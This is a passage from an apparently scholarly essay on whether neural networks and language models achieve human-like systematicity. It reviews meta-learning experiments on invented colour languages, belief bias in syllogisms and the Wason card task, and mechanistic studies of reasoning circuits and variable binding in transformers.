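The examples show that kiki applies last, so it divides the instruction in two. The left half, "dax blicket zup", gives red yellow red, and the right half, "zup fep", gives yellow yellow yellow. Swapping the halves gives yellow yellow yellow red yellow red. To get this answer, the learner has to use zup in two roles in which it never appeared and apply three rules in the right order.

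People gave exactly the right row in 80.7% of cases. A guess would be right 2.8% of the time for a row of two discs, and far less often for a longer one. People got 72.5% right when the answer was longer than any row in the examples. Lake and Baroni excluded five of their 30 recruits for missing simple check questions, and dropped answers from people who couldn't reproduce the examples within three attempts, so these figures describe attentive participants.

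The mistakes showed clear patterns. In 24.4% of them, the person turned each word into one disc, as if fep were also a colour. In 23.3% of the mistakes with kiki, the person kept the discs in the order of the words, which would make "dax kiki lug" red blue.

### Training on 100,000 small languages

A standard transformer trained on the 14 examples in the usual way got none of the ten queries right in any of ten runs, even though Lake and Baroni gave it an unfair advantage by keeping the weights that came closest to the right answers on the test.

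Their own method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), uses the same kind of network but changes the training. Each of 100,000 training episodes has its own small language, with four colour words and three function words whose rules a program draws at random. The network receives a query and all the examples for that language as one string, and has to produce the correct discs. The word dax may mean green in one episode and act as a function that repeats its neighbour in the next. Because storing a fixed meaning for dax in the weights doesn't help, training rewards the network for inferring meanings from the examples and recombining them.

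The weights stay fixed after training, so anything the network learns about the test language, it learns while processing that language as another input string. Lake and Baroni made sure that no training language had the same set of rules as the test language, even with the words and colours swapped. The network has only about 1.4 million weights.

The main version of the network was trained on answers of which about 20% were deliberately wrong. Half of these had one disc for each word, and in the other half a function word could take its two arguments in the wrong order. A second version learned from correct answers only.

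| | People | Network, answers drawn at random from its probabilities | Network, most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All queries | 80.7% | 82.4% | 100% |
| Answers longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% | 100% |
| Errors with one disc for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% | no errors |
| Errors with kiki that keep the word order | 23.3% | 13.8% | no errors |

The network's figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs. GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, got 58% right. Russin and colleagues note that the examples in its prompt were sorted by length for that test. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the score is a poor guide to current models.

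The close match between 80.7% and 82.4% is less impressive because Lake and Baroni chose the types of error in the training answers and set the share of wrong answers to fit the human error rate. They did not choose which queries would be hard for the network, and these were fairly similar to the ones people found hard, with a correlation of 0.79 over the ten queries.

Lake and Baroni also compared how well different models predict the participants' answers. They used the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to the participants' actual answers. Values closer to zero mean better predictions.

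| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Symbolic rules with random lapses | −538.8 |
| Network trained on correct answers only | −496.9 |
| Network trained partly on human-like errors | −358.1 |
| Symbolic rules with human-like errors | −357.2 |

The model with random lapses is much like System A in the example of three systems with the same score, because it has the whole cluster and occasionally slips. It fits people badly because their errors follow patterns. But when the symbolic model makes the same kinds of errors as people, it predicts their responses as well as the network does. This test therefore gives no reason to prefer a network to a set of rules as an account of how people did the task.

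The network did better in a second experiment, where 29 people guessed the meanings of seven instructions, such as "fep fep", without seeing any examples. Most people chose one disc for each word, kept the discs in order, and gave different words different colours. A network trained on other participants' guesses predicted these responses much better than a symbolic model with those three preferences built in (−693.1 against −1,008.5). Because the task has no right answers, this result shows that the network can model people's guesses but gives little evidence about whether it is systematic.

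MLC also worked on established tests for neural networks. In one of them, SCAN, a network must turn commands such as "walk twice" into a list of actions. In its best-known version, the word "jump" appears only by itself in training. With ordinary training, the transformer had an error rate of 99.27% on new commands containing "jump", and MLC reduced this to 0.22%. When the test required longer lists of actions than any in training, MLC failed every time. Lake and Baroni class this as a failure of productivity, which Fodor and Pylyshyn also distinguished from systematicity. A good score on SCAN is not strong evidence of structure. Vegner and colleagues cite Jasmijn Bastings and others, who argue that simple modelling tricks are enough to do well on it.

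### A hundred new queries

Ten queries are a small sample of a language. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept Lake and Baroni's examples and test language but generated 100 new queries at random and ran each one under every possible assignment of words and colours. They used the version of the network trained only on correct answers, so its mistakes can't be imitations of human ones.

The network solved 51 of the queries under every labelling, 24 under some labellings but not others, and 25 under none.

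Changing the labelling changes what the task is about but not its form, like changing the names in a word problem. If the network had the whole cluster and made random errors, like System A, its failures would be spread thinly across all the queries. With even a 1% error rate, it would almost certainly fail at least once on any query tested under thousands of labellings, yet it answered 51 queries correctly every time. The 25 queries it always failed resemble the stable absences of Systems B and C. On the other 24, its failures depended on particular names or colours, which suggests content-specific computation.

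It is harder to tell whether the 25 total failures are item-specific gaps. The queries were random, so the ones that failed may have been longer or more complex than the rest. Ruling this out would require queries matched for length and complexity.

### One query under 4,320 labellings

To look for such a match, Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the query pattern worked through above, "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", in which zup stands for whichever word appeared only by itself in the examples. They ran it under 4,320 labellings, first with the examples in Lake and Baroni's fixed order and then with the examples shuffled. Brenden Lake had suggested the shuffling in correspondence, to check that the failure did not depend on one particular order.

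| The network's answer | Examples in fixed order | Examples shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (kiki applies last) | 1,993 (46%) | 2,785 (64%) |
| Fits a second reading (blicket applies last) | 1,045 (24%) | 934 (22%) |
| Fits no reading | 1,282 (30%) | 601 (14%) |

Goodale and Mascarenhas say that accuracy is at most 70% in the fixed order and 86% with shuffling. This scoring accepts the second reading as correct, which is generous because blicket takes a single colour word on each side in all the examples. The figures are 46% and 64% by the strict standard that Lake and Baroni applied to people. The shuffled result is probably the fairer measure of the network, because its training examples were always shuffled. But the order of the examples doesn't affect what the words mean, so the 18-point gain from shuffling is a sign of fragility.

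Accuracy also depended on which colour belonged to the held-out word. With the examples in the fixed order, the network was right 62% of the time when that colour was green, 56% when it was blue, and only 16% when it was yellow. With the examples shuffled, accuracy still ranged from 41% for yellow to 76% for red. Each figure comes from 720 labellings and has a standard error below two points, so chance can't explain the spread. Nothing in the task makes yellow special either, since a program paired colours and words at random in training.

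The network had solved a very similar query, "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", in Lake and Baroni's test. Goodale and Mascarenhas compare the network to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne". The two queries match in length and function words, but only the one the network failed tests the order of the parts. In the one it solved, zup fills all three places, so the answer is six yellow discs whether kiki or blicket applies last, and a network that gets the order of the parts wrong can still answer correctly. The differences between colours are better evidence against systematicity, because there the query stays exactly the same.

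### Repeating something four times

The function words in the training languages always produced between two and eight discs. Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the meaning of "fep" from "three times" to other numbers and showed the network matching examples. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, though less reliably as the number approached eight, which was also rarer in training. It could not learn to repeat a colour once or nine times.

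The network might have failed at nine because of a limit on output, since it had never had to produce a row that long. Such a limit can't explain its failure at one, where it only had to leave the colour unchanged. The network even failed when the query was identical to one of its examples and it only had to copy the answer.

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested how much the results depended on the training languages by training new networks on different mixtures of them. When they left out rules that produce four discs, the network could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although it had been trained on both smaller and larger numbers. Of all the experiment's results, this is the closest to the mind that can simplify conjunctions with three or five members but not with four. A network trained on an even mixture of lengths from two to eight had trouble generalising at all.

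Lake and Baroni had already conceded part of this. Their best network could infer some rules absent from training, but they wrote that meta-learning succeeds only when the new language resembles the practised ones. Russin and colleagues therefore see two ways to understand the result. Perhaps people can combine ideas in entirely new domains, in which case the network is an inadequate model of them. Or perhaps human systematicity is also confined to domains that evolution or earlier learning has prepared, and the network differs from people only in having had narrower preparation. The second possibility is worth taking seriously for unfamiliar kinds of task, but it does not help explain the case of the number four.

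### Failures on the languages set aside for checking

Lake and Baroni had also set aside 200 languages to monitor training. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of these languages used a combination of three function rules that had already appeared in training with different words. The network could have memorised these combinations and then only had to work out which word stood for which rule. This objection doesn't apply to the language that people learned, because Lake and Baroni had kept its combination out of training, although the network had practised individual rules of the same kind.

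Woydt and colleagues then ran every query in the 200 languages ten times. In the three worst languages, the network was right 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. The researchers seem to have used the version trained partly on human-like errors, which is meant to get about one answer in five wrong, so it may have learned to make some of these mistakes. But if each answer had an 80% chance of being right, the lowest of 200 scores based on 100 answers each should be about 69%, well above the network's scores in those three languages.

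In the worst case, the network confused a word that doubles what precedes it with a word that triples it. The doubling word appeared in only one example, where a colour was tripled and then doubled to give six discs. Other examples showed that the tripling word gives three, so the remaining word had to mean doubling, but the network often treated it as another tripling word. A person might make the same mistake at first and then notice that it conflicts with the example, whereas the network answers in a single pass without checking its answer. Woydt and colleagues regard this as a major weakness of the training method, and they want systems that can test a rule against the examples and correct it.

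Errors differ in whether they follow a rule. A learner who always applies the wrong function word last makes many mistakes but is consistent, and may only have started from a wrong assumption. In another invented language, the network interpreted one function word in an unintended but stable way, but its answers changed when particular colours appeared in the query. Most human errors in Lake and Baroni's experiment were of types that a consistent misreading could explain, though the published totals don't show whether each person kept to one misreading.

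### Whether matching people answers the challenge

Lake and Baroni model people's errors because Fodor and Pylyshyn relied on what everyone supposedly knows about speakers rather than on measurements. When tested, people are right about four times in five, and a good model of the mind should predict their wrong answers too. By this standard, a network that errs as people do is a better model of them than a machine that never errs.

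Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that the challenge was to explain what produces the behaviour, not to imitate it. Someone who stumbles over a sentence about Bill because of a bad experience with a man of that name still has the ability to understand it. If such errors come from the circumstances, reproducing them does not explain the ability. The network could also imitate people fairly easily in this case because it had practised the same task, with rules from the same family and human-like errors mixed in.

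Goodale and Mascarenhas found failures tied to the colour yellow in the version trained on correct answers. These failures count against a defence that treats that version as a model of competence and attributes people's errors to performance.

They are right about what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked, but a little too strict when they complain that Lake and Baroni never say how their training would guarantee or explain systematicity. The training offers at least the beginnings of an explanation, because any network that could handle "dax fep" but not "zup fep" would have been penalised repeatedly, in thousands of languages. Woydt and colleagues make a related point. One systematic network might merely implement a symbolic system, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism. Lake and Baroni's method did not reliably produce one.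 They trained and selected the network that failed themselves, and many of its failures occurred well inside the range it had been trained on.

The critics' evidence also has a gap, because they never gave their new queries to people. They strongly suspect that people would not fail as the network does, and they argue that those who claim to have met the challenge should do the testing. Their suspicion is reasonable for some of the results, since it would be very surprising if people could learn to repeat a disc three or five times but not four, or if they did far worse whenever the new word meant yellow. It is less certain for long queries with two or three function words. People made many mistakes with kiki, and some of them might well apply blicket last, as the network did in about a quarter of its answers. The original experiment needed 25 usable participants for an average of 23 minutes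 each, so testing this would be inexpensive.

*Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (Irie and Lake, 2024) restates the general case for Lake's approach. Irie and Lake argue that networks failed older tests because nobody had trained them for what the tests measure. Ordinary training gives a network no incentive or practice in combining known parts in new ways, and they argue that researchers underestimated networks as a result.

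Irie and Lake also disagree with Goodale and Mascarenhas about whether MLC deserves to be called learning to learn. In an alternative method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), training finds good starting weights, which the network then adjusts for each new task. Goodale and Mascarenhas consider MAML more powerful because a network that can still adjust its weights can pick up new symbols, which Lake and Baroni's network cannot do. They would rather call MLC a kind of pretraining. Irie and Lake consider MLC the better approach because it learns the whole procedure by which the network takes in new examples, while MAML learns only where to start. They also say that MLC often performs better.

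Whether practice of this kind could explain human systematicity is a separate question. Lake and Baroni admit that no child trains on 100,000 artificial grammars. They suggest only that children may get better at combining words with practice, and they cite evidence that the ability to compose functions changes between infancy and preschool age.

### More data or more varied data

If practice on many different tasks can produce systematic behaviour, a language model's enormous training text might supply that practice without anyone designing the tasks. Russin and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the next word is a kind of meta-learning. Internet text includes idioms that a model can memorise, but also passages that introduce a new term and then use it. The best way to predict the rest of such a passage is to learn the term from context and combine it with familiar words.

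A version of GPT-3 got only 16.7% right on SCAN when its prompt contained a few examples in the standard form, but 99.7% when the prompt showed intermediate steps and arranged the examples from easy to hard. Critics can take this difference as a sign that the ability is fragile, but Russin and colleagues answer that people's performance also depends heavily on how the experimenter explains the task.

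Increasing size alone has not always helped models handle new combinations. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study in which Linlu Qiu and others asked models of different sizes to translate sentences into formal meanings. After further training on the task, larger models were generally no better at new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes worse. With examples in the prompt, larger models did improve, but smaller models with further training still did better than them.

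A controlled experiment with images points to variety. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount of training data separately from the number of concepts and the share of their possible combinations that the data covered. They found that variety, and not the sheer amount of data, drove generalisation to new combinations. As coverage grew, the networks came to represent an object as a sum with one part for each property. If r(red square) is the network's representation of a red square, then

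r(red square) = r(red circle) + r(blue square) − r(blue circle)

so a network that has seen the three objects on the right can represent the fourth without ever having seen it. Uselis and colleagues prove that with this structure, a few combinations are enough for perfect generalisation. The widely used vision models DINO and CLIP did better than chance but were far from perfect, which suggests that they have the structure only in part.

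This result bears on why abilities occur together, which Lake and Baroni's experiment left mostly open. A network that stores one part for each colour and one for each shape can represent every combination for the same reason that a system with symbols and a rule can. But a plain sum of parts doesn't record their order, so it can't distinguish "John loves the girl" from "the girl loves John" without something like Smolensky's tensor products.

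Not every kind of variety helps, either. Goodale and Mascarenhas's worst network was trained on an even mixture of lengths, even though that is in one sense more varied than Lake and Baroni's original mixture, which favoured short rows. This result doesn't contradict the vision experiment, because that experiment varied which concepts occurred together, while Goodale and Mascarenhas varied how often rules of each length occurred. Together, the two results show that "train on more varied data" is too vague to follow.

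Whether a network learns from its input or by changing its weights also seems to matter. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* trained a network on many tasks, then tested it on combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples. The network handled them well and, like people, did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed. Russin and colleagues report that both language models and specially trained networks combined things much better when they learned from examples in their input than when they had to store the examples in their weights. The reversal experiments showed the same difference between facts in the prompt and facts learned in training.

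Vegner and colleagues propose measuring how fast the need for data grows. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes make 30 concepts and 1,000 combinations. A systematic learner should need data roughly in proportion to the 30 concepts, while a learner that treats each combination as a separate item needs an amount closer to proportional to the 1,000 combinations. The gap widens quickly as the number of properties rises. Most of the studies they cite found results closer to the second pattern. In one, the number of training steps that image generators needed to learn a new combination rose exponentially with the number of properties in which it differed from familiar ones. In another, the amount of data that transformers needed to learn combinations of simple procedures grew faster than linearly.

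## Logical arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions

Syllogisms allow a direct test of whether people and models have the systematicity of inference that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. A syllogism relates three categories in two premises and a conclusion, so an experimenter can keep its form and length fixed and change only the words. One form is:

> No A are B. Some C are B. Therefore, some C are not A.

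This form is valid, which means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. An argument can be valid even if its premises are false. The psychologists Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) used the following arguments, slightly reworded here, in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |
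| Invalid | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |

Both valid arguments have the form above. In the one with the unbelievable conclusion, the cheap cigarettes can't be addictive because nothing addictive is cheap. The invalid argument with the believable conclusion has the same premises. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, those premises could still be true, but the conclusion would be false.

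### Belief bias in people

Evans and colleagues first tested 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic in England. Each student read four short passages written like newspaper articles, with the premises worked into the text. After each passage, the student decided whether a conclusion followed, assuming everything in the passage was true. Two more experiments used the same kind of problem. The table shows how many students accepted each conclusion.

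| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Second (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Third (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

Psychologists call this pattern belief bias. In the first experiment, 92% of students accepted a valid argument when its conclusion was believable, but only 46% did when it was hard to believe. The 92% is not evidence that they drew the inference, because they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions just as often. Validity affected their answers only when the conclusion was hard to believe, where acceptance rose from 8% for invalid arguments to 46% for valid ones.

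The second experiment showed that the bias didn't depend on the passages or on having to explain the answers. In the third, the instructions told students twice to say yes if and only if the conclusion followed logically, but they still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. *Necessity, possibility and belief* later compared arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions to abstract or neutral ones. It found bias in both directions, though the tendency to reject unbelievable conclusions was stronger.

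Averages like these could come from a mixture of students who reasoned logically and students who went by belief. The third experiment helps to check this, because each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. The arguments differed in topic, and their premises were worded differently but were logically equivalent. Of the 16 students who accepted one of these arguments, nine accepted the other. Of the 16 who rejected it, eight accepted the other. A student's answer to one argument was therefore almost no help in predicting their answer to the other. The sample was too small to rule out a weak link, and because each student judged each argument only once, we can't tell slips from gaps specific to one argument. But the results don't look like what we'd expect if each student either could make the inference or couldn't.

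In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two explanations of why belief in a conclusion affects people's judgments more when the argument is invalid. The first is that people check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. The second is that they misunderstand logical necessity, and may accept a conclusion because the premises allow it. Evans and colleagues doubted the first explanation, since students who thought aloud were only slightly more likely to consult the premises when the conclusion was unbelievable. A 1986 doctoral thesis from Plymouth, *An investigation into belief biases in reasoning*, favoured the first explanation because extended instruction on logical interpretation did not remove the effect. If the first explanation is right, many people can judge validity but don't always try to.

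### Four cards and a rule

In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a harder test. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Participants choose the cards they would have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The right choice is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 can break the rule. Most people choose D, but choose 3 much more often than 7. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) reports that even mathematics students and academic mathematicians got less than half of such abstract problems right.

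In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine they were police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar. The cards stood for customers, and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that 75% solved this version by checking the beer drinker and the underage customer. Some of the improvement may come from a change in the task, even though the logical form is the same. With letters and numbers, people must find out whether a rule is true, while in the bar they take the rule for granted and look for someone breaking it.

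It is well established that people find the abstract task difficult. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined hundreds of experiments and confirmed that people tend to overlook one of the cards that could break the rule. They also compared people's choices with 10,000 simulated experiments in which each card was chosen independently. People's combinations of cards were more regular than the simulated ones, which counts against theories that people decide on each card independently.

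The explanation is less settled. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) summarises the same three researchers' later analysis of 228 experiments. They propose that people intuitively select the cards that match the rule, and select possible counterexamples when they deliberate. Critics quoted in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) object that the proposed model often doesn't fit the data and that some tests meant to eliminate its rivals can't do so.

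Realistic content doesn't always help. According to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*, Griggs and Cox tested American participants on two scenarios, about travel and postage, that had helped people in earlier British experiments, and found no benefit. The postage scenario used a rule about stamps for sealed and unsealed envelopes, and Britain had a cheaper rate for unsealed mail.

These results led psychologists to suspect that people reason with knowledge that is more general than particular memories but less general than formal logic. For example, someone might have a rule for permissions, which is to check anyone who is doing the restricted thing and anyone who doesn't meet the condition. The rule would apply to drinking, driving and parachuting, but not to letters and numbers. In 1985, Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak called such rules pragmatic reasoning schemas.

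### The same problems for people and models

Lampinen and colleagues gave people and language models the same newly written problems. They tested 625 people online in 2023, then another 360 who were offered a bonus for solving the card problem. The models were Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5, all from 2022 or 2023. The models chose between fixed answers without writing out any steps.

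The easiest problems were comparisons such as "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are…", with "bigger than seas" and "smaller than seas" as the options. People and models did well on these whether or not the right answer was believable. The syllogisms were grouped into 12 clusters of four, with valid and invalid arguments about the same things. All the models, like the people, were more accurate when belief and logic pointed to the same answer. Arguments that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models, even among arguments of the same type.

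On the card problem, people did no better overall than chance, which was one in six because everyone had to choose exactly two cards. They did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, such as "cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion". The models also did better with realistic rules, although the difference was only marginally significant for two of them.

The models and people also differed in several ways:

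- The models generally solved the card problem more often than people did. People usually chose the two cards named in the rule, while the models made this mistake less often and more often chose a card to which the rule didn't apply.
- Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 judged syllogisms mostly by their content. Unlike people and the other models, they weren't more sensitive to logic when the conclusion was unbelievable.
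- Some PaLM 2 models handled card rules made of nonsense words about as well as realistic ones.

The exact errors are weak evidence because they depended on how Lampinen and colleagues scored the answers. Their main results correct for how likely the model was to give each answer before it was given the question. Without this correction, the largest PaLM 2 model got more than 75% of the card problems right in every condition, and several models called every syllogism valid. The models whose answers still varied showed the same advantage for believable or realistic content.

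Lampinen and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the gap between the scores of its top two choices. The models were more confident on comparisons and syllogisms that people answered quickly, even after controlling for the type of problem and whether the answers were right. The link was clear for comparisons (t = −3.39) but barely significant for syllogisms (t = −2.03), and there was no link for the card problem. This suggests that some of the same features make a problem hard for people and models, but it doesn't show that they solve it in the same way.

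The resemblance between models and people could have two causes. Models may have copied human mistakes from their training text, or relying on belief may be useful for both, since most of what people encounter and most of what models read is believable. A model that favors familiar conclusions will usually predict the next words well, even if this leads to errors in an experiment designed to separate belief from logic.

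Newer models vary widely in how much plausibility affects their accuracy. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, comparing those where logic and plausibility agreed with those where they conflicted. Accuracy differed between the two groups by less than 2 percentage points for the best models and by as much as 46.9 points for weaker ones. So language models need not have a strong belief bias. But the best models could have achieved these scores either by applying a general rule regardless of plausibility or by having just enough rules to cover the test.

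### A circuit for syllogisms

To find out how a model solves syllogisms, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked inside GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They gave it incomplete arguments such as this one:

> All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are …

They counted an answer as right if the model gave C a higher score than B, so guessing would be right half the time. They used activation patching, as in the arithmetic study of Llama 3, and found a circuit that works in four stages.

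1. Early attention heads pick up "A are B" from the first premise and raise the score of B, which is the wrong answer.
2. Other heads respond to the fact that B appears in both premises.
3. A head in layer 11 lowers the score of the repeated term, B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, where it overtakes B.

None of these stages depends on what the letters stand for. The circuit also worked with numbers in place of letters, and with "Each … is" in place of "All … are". When Kim and colleagues ablated all the attention heads outside the circuit, the model performed as well as before on arguments with letters.

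Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with ordinary words. One argument had true premises (all men are humans, all humans are mortal) and another had a false one (all people are blond, so all pilots are blond). Ablating the circuit reduced performance on both kinds, so the model was still using it. But the circuit alone restored performance only when the premises were true. Changing the subject of the argument should make no difference, and with letters the average change was zero, but with words it lowered the right answer's lead by 0.66 on average. They conclude that extra heads carrying knowledge about the world contaminate a mechanism that is otherwise independent of content.

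The evidence for contamination is less clear than this suggests. If stored beliefs only interfered with reasoning, ablating the heads that carry them should have improved performance on false premises. Instead, the circuit did worse without the other heads, so some of them must have supported the right answer. The experiment does show that the model combines a mechanism that doesn't depend on content with others that do.

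Results from some of the later models tested support interference better. Llama-3.2-1B, released in 2024, got 100% right with letters, 81% with true premises and 70% with false ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 100%, 99% and 90%. If these models had only rules tied to particular subjects, letters should have been the hardest case, unless their training text contained many syllogisms with letters.

A mechanism can ignore content without being logical, though. "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are C" is invalid, but it repeats B, so suppressing B would also favour C here. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, so they can't show that the circuit distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones.

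The results for other forms also suggest something narrower than a rule of logic. Across 15 valid forms, GPT-2 Medium's accuracy ranged from 4% to 84%. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which the model scored at least 60%, and these contained only "all" and "some" statements. The gaps are especially clear in four forms that lead to the conclusion "Some C are not A".

| Premises | Accuracy of GPT-2 Medium |
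|---|---|
| No B are A. Some C are B. | 18% |
| No A are B. Some C are B. | 9% |
| No B are A. Some B are C. | 53% |
| No A are B. Some B are C. | 53% |

These pairs of premises are logically equivalent, because "No A are B" means the same as "No B are A", and "Some C are B" the same as "Some B are C". The first stage of the circuit may explain the difference. The model scored far below chance on the first two forms, where the premise "Some C are B" could lead it to complete "Some C are not" with B. In the other two forms, no premise has C followed by B.

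In the third experiment by Evans and colleagues, students judged arguments of the second and third forms. For each form, they accepted 91% of the believable conclusions and 53% of the unbelievable ones, so rewording the premises made no difference to how often they accepted the conclusion. Their task differed from GPT-2 Medium's because they judged complete arguments, but by this measure they were more systematic than the model, despite their belief bias.

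### One general rule or many rules tied to content

A reasoner could show content effects even if it has a general rule for each argument form, because its beliefs could interfere with the result. Suppose that validity adds 2 points to an argument's score and invalidity subtracts 2, while a believable conclusion adds 3 and an unbelievable one subtracts 3. If the reasoner accepts any argument with a positive score, it will reject a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, because 2 − 3 = −1. But if it can reduce the influence of belief from 3 points to 1, the score becomes 2 − 1 = 1 and it will accept the argument. The earlier rejection would be a failure of performance, because the reasoner already had the general rule.

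Alternatively, the reasoner may have no general rule, only separate rules for drinking ages, animals, money and so on. Its computation would then be content-specific, and ignoring its beliefs wouldn't help it with a subject for which it has no rule. It could look logical on familiar subjects and still be close to a punctate mind. The two accounts predict different results when conditions change.

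| Change | General rule with interference | Rules tied to content |
|---|---|---|
| Letters or nonsense words | Few beliefs to interfere, so accuracy should be good | Few rules apply, so accuracy should be poor |
| More time | Conflicts between logic and belief should become easier, whatever the subject | Should help mainly on familiar subjects |
| Instruction or examples on one subject | Benefit should carry over to others | Benefit should stay with similar subjects |
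| Written steps | Should keep the premises in view and weaken the influence of belief | Should leave gaps where no rule applies |

Giving a reasoner more time is the best test of whether it already had the rule, because extra time adds no information. Instruction and written steps could give it a general method it lacked, so an improvement after either wouldn't prove that it already had the rule.

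### Effects of time, instruction and written steps

Jonathan Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes reported in 2005 that belief bias increases when people have to answer syllogisms quickly, as the interference account predicts. Similarly, in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, people's slower answers tended to be more accurate when belief and logic conflicted, but the result was only marginally significant.

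On the card problem, people who took longer were more accurate, but the difference was clear only with realistic rules. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds, did better than chance on realistic rules and stayed close to chance on arbitrary ones. This better fits the view that people reason with rules tied to content, but it is not conclusive, because these people chose to take longer and may have differed from the rest in other ways. Lampinen and colleagues also saw hints that slower people did better on arbitrary rules, but had too few participants to confirm it.

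Stricter instructions have had mixed effects on belief bias. The bias persisted under such instructions in the third experiment by Evans and colleagues. *Debiasing by instruction* also found that it persisted when the instructions stressed logical necessity, in contrast with an earlier experiment by Newstead and others. If people had a general rule and only needed a reminder to use it, stricter instructions should have helped more consistently.

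When students thinking aloud mentioned only the conclusion, they rejected 70% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and accepted 73% of the invalid arguments with believable ones. When they worked from the premises to the conclusion, these rates fell to 30% and 54%. The students were not assigned to these approaches, so better reasoners may have chosen the better one. Even so, the remaining bias shows that belief still influences people who attend to the premises.

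Solved examples affected the older models differently from task to task. On the simple comparisons, Chinchilla relied heavily on belief when it had no instructions, but a few solved examples brought it close to a perfect score. That suggests it could already make the inference and needed a clearer task. On syllogisms, five examples only slightly reduced its belief bias. On the card problem, they improved its answers to realistic rules more than its answers to arbitrary ones, so the content effect grew. The interference account fits the comparison result, while an account based on rules tied to content better fits the card result.

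Evidence on written steps in recent models comes mainly from other kinds of reasoning. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise their conclusions when new evidence conflicts with their earlier beliefs. Bias towards the earlier belief was significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, but it was suppressed when Qwen3-32B used extended thinking. The interference account predicts this result, though the model may instead have used the extra steps to carry out a procedure that it can't complete in a single pass. Written steps also don't always stop misleading content from affecting the answer, since models that wrote out their working still subtracted the small kiwis in the altered mathematics problems.

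## A network that moved from shortcuts to a general rule

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer from scratch on short computer programs and examined it at many points during training. It began with shortcuts and later learned a rule that covers almost every case. By contrast, researchers who followed Pythia-6.9B through its training saw only a gradual build-up of small arithmetic rules.

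### Following a chain of assignments

Each program has 16 lines that give a value to a variable, and then a query. The variables are the 26 lower-case letters, and each receives either a single digit or the value of another variable. Here is a shorter program of the same kind:

```
1  d = 2
2  e = d
3  a = 5
4  b = a
5  f = e
6  c = b
7  #c:
```

The last line is a query for the value of c. Line 6 sets c to b, line 4 sets b to a, and line 3 sets a to 5, so the answer is 5 after three "hops". The lines about d, e and f are distractors, but they would matter if the query were for f, whose value is 2. The task requires variable binding, which means linking a name to a value so that a later step can use the name to find the value.

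Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 programs, trained the network on 450,000 and kept 49,000 for the final test. Chains of one, two, three and four hops were equally common. In early experiments with simpler programs, networks had solved the task by shortcuts, so they made long distracting chains common so that a network couldn't succeed just by picking the longest chain. When a new line extended an existing chain, the chance of choosing a given chain was proportional to the cube of its length. A three-line chain was 27 times as likely to grow as a one-line chain.

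The transformer had 12 layers and 37.8 million weights, about 1/200 as many weights as the smaller Llama 3, and was trained on no other text. It went through three phases.

| Training steps | Accuracy | How the network answered |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 800 | about 12% | With a digit, but no method for choosing it |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | about 56% | Mostly with the number on line 1 or line 2 |
| After 14,000 | rising to over 99.9% | By following the chain, with one exception described below |

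The shortcuts often worked because line 1 always contains a number and long chains tend to start early. In the short program, the number on line 1 is right for f but wrong for c. During the middle phase, the network got over 90% of programs right when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% right when it was on line 2. By step 14,000, it had been through the training programs about twice. Five more training runs from other random starting points went through the same three phases.

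### How the number reaches the answer

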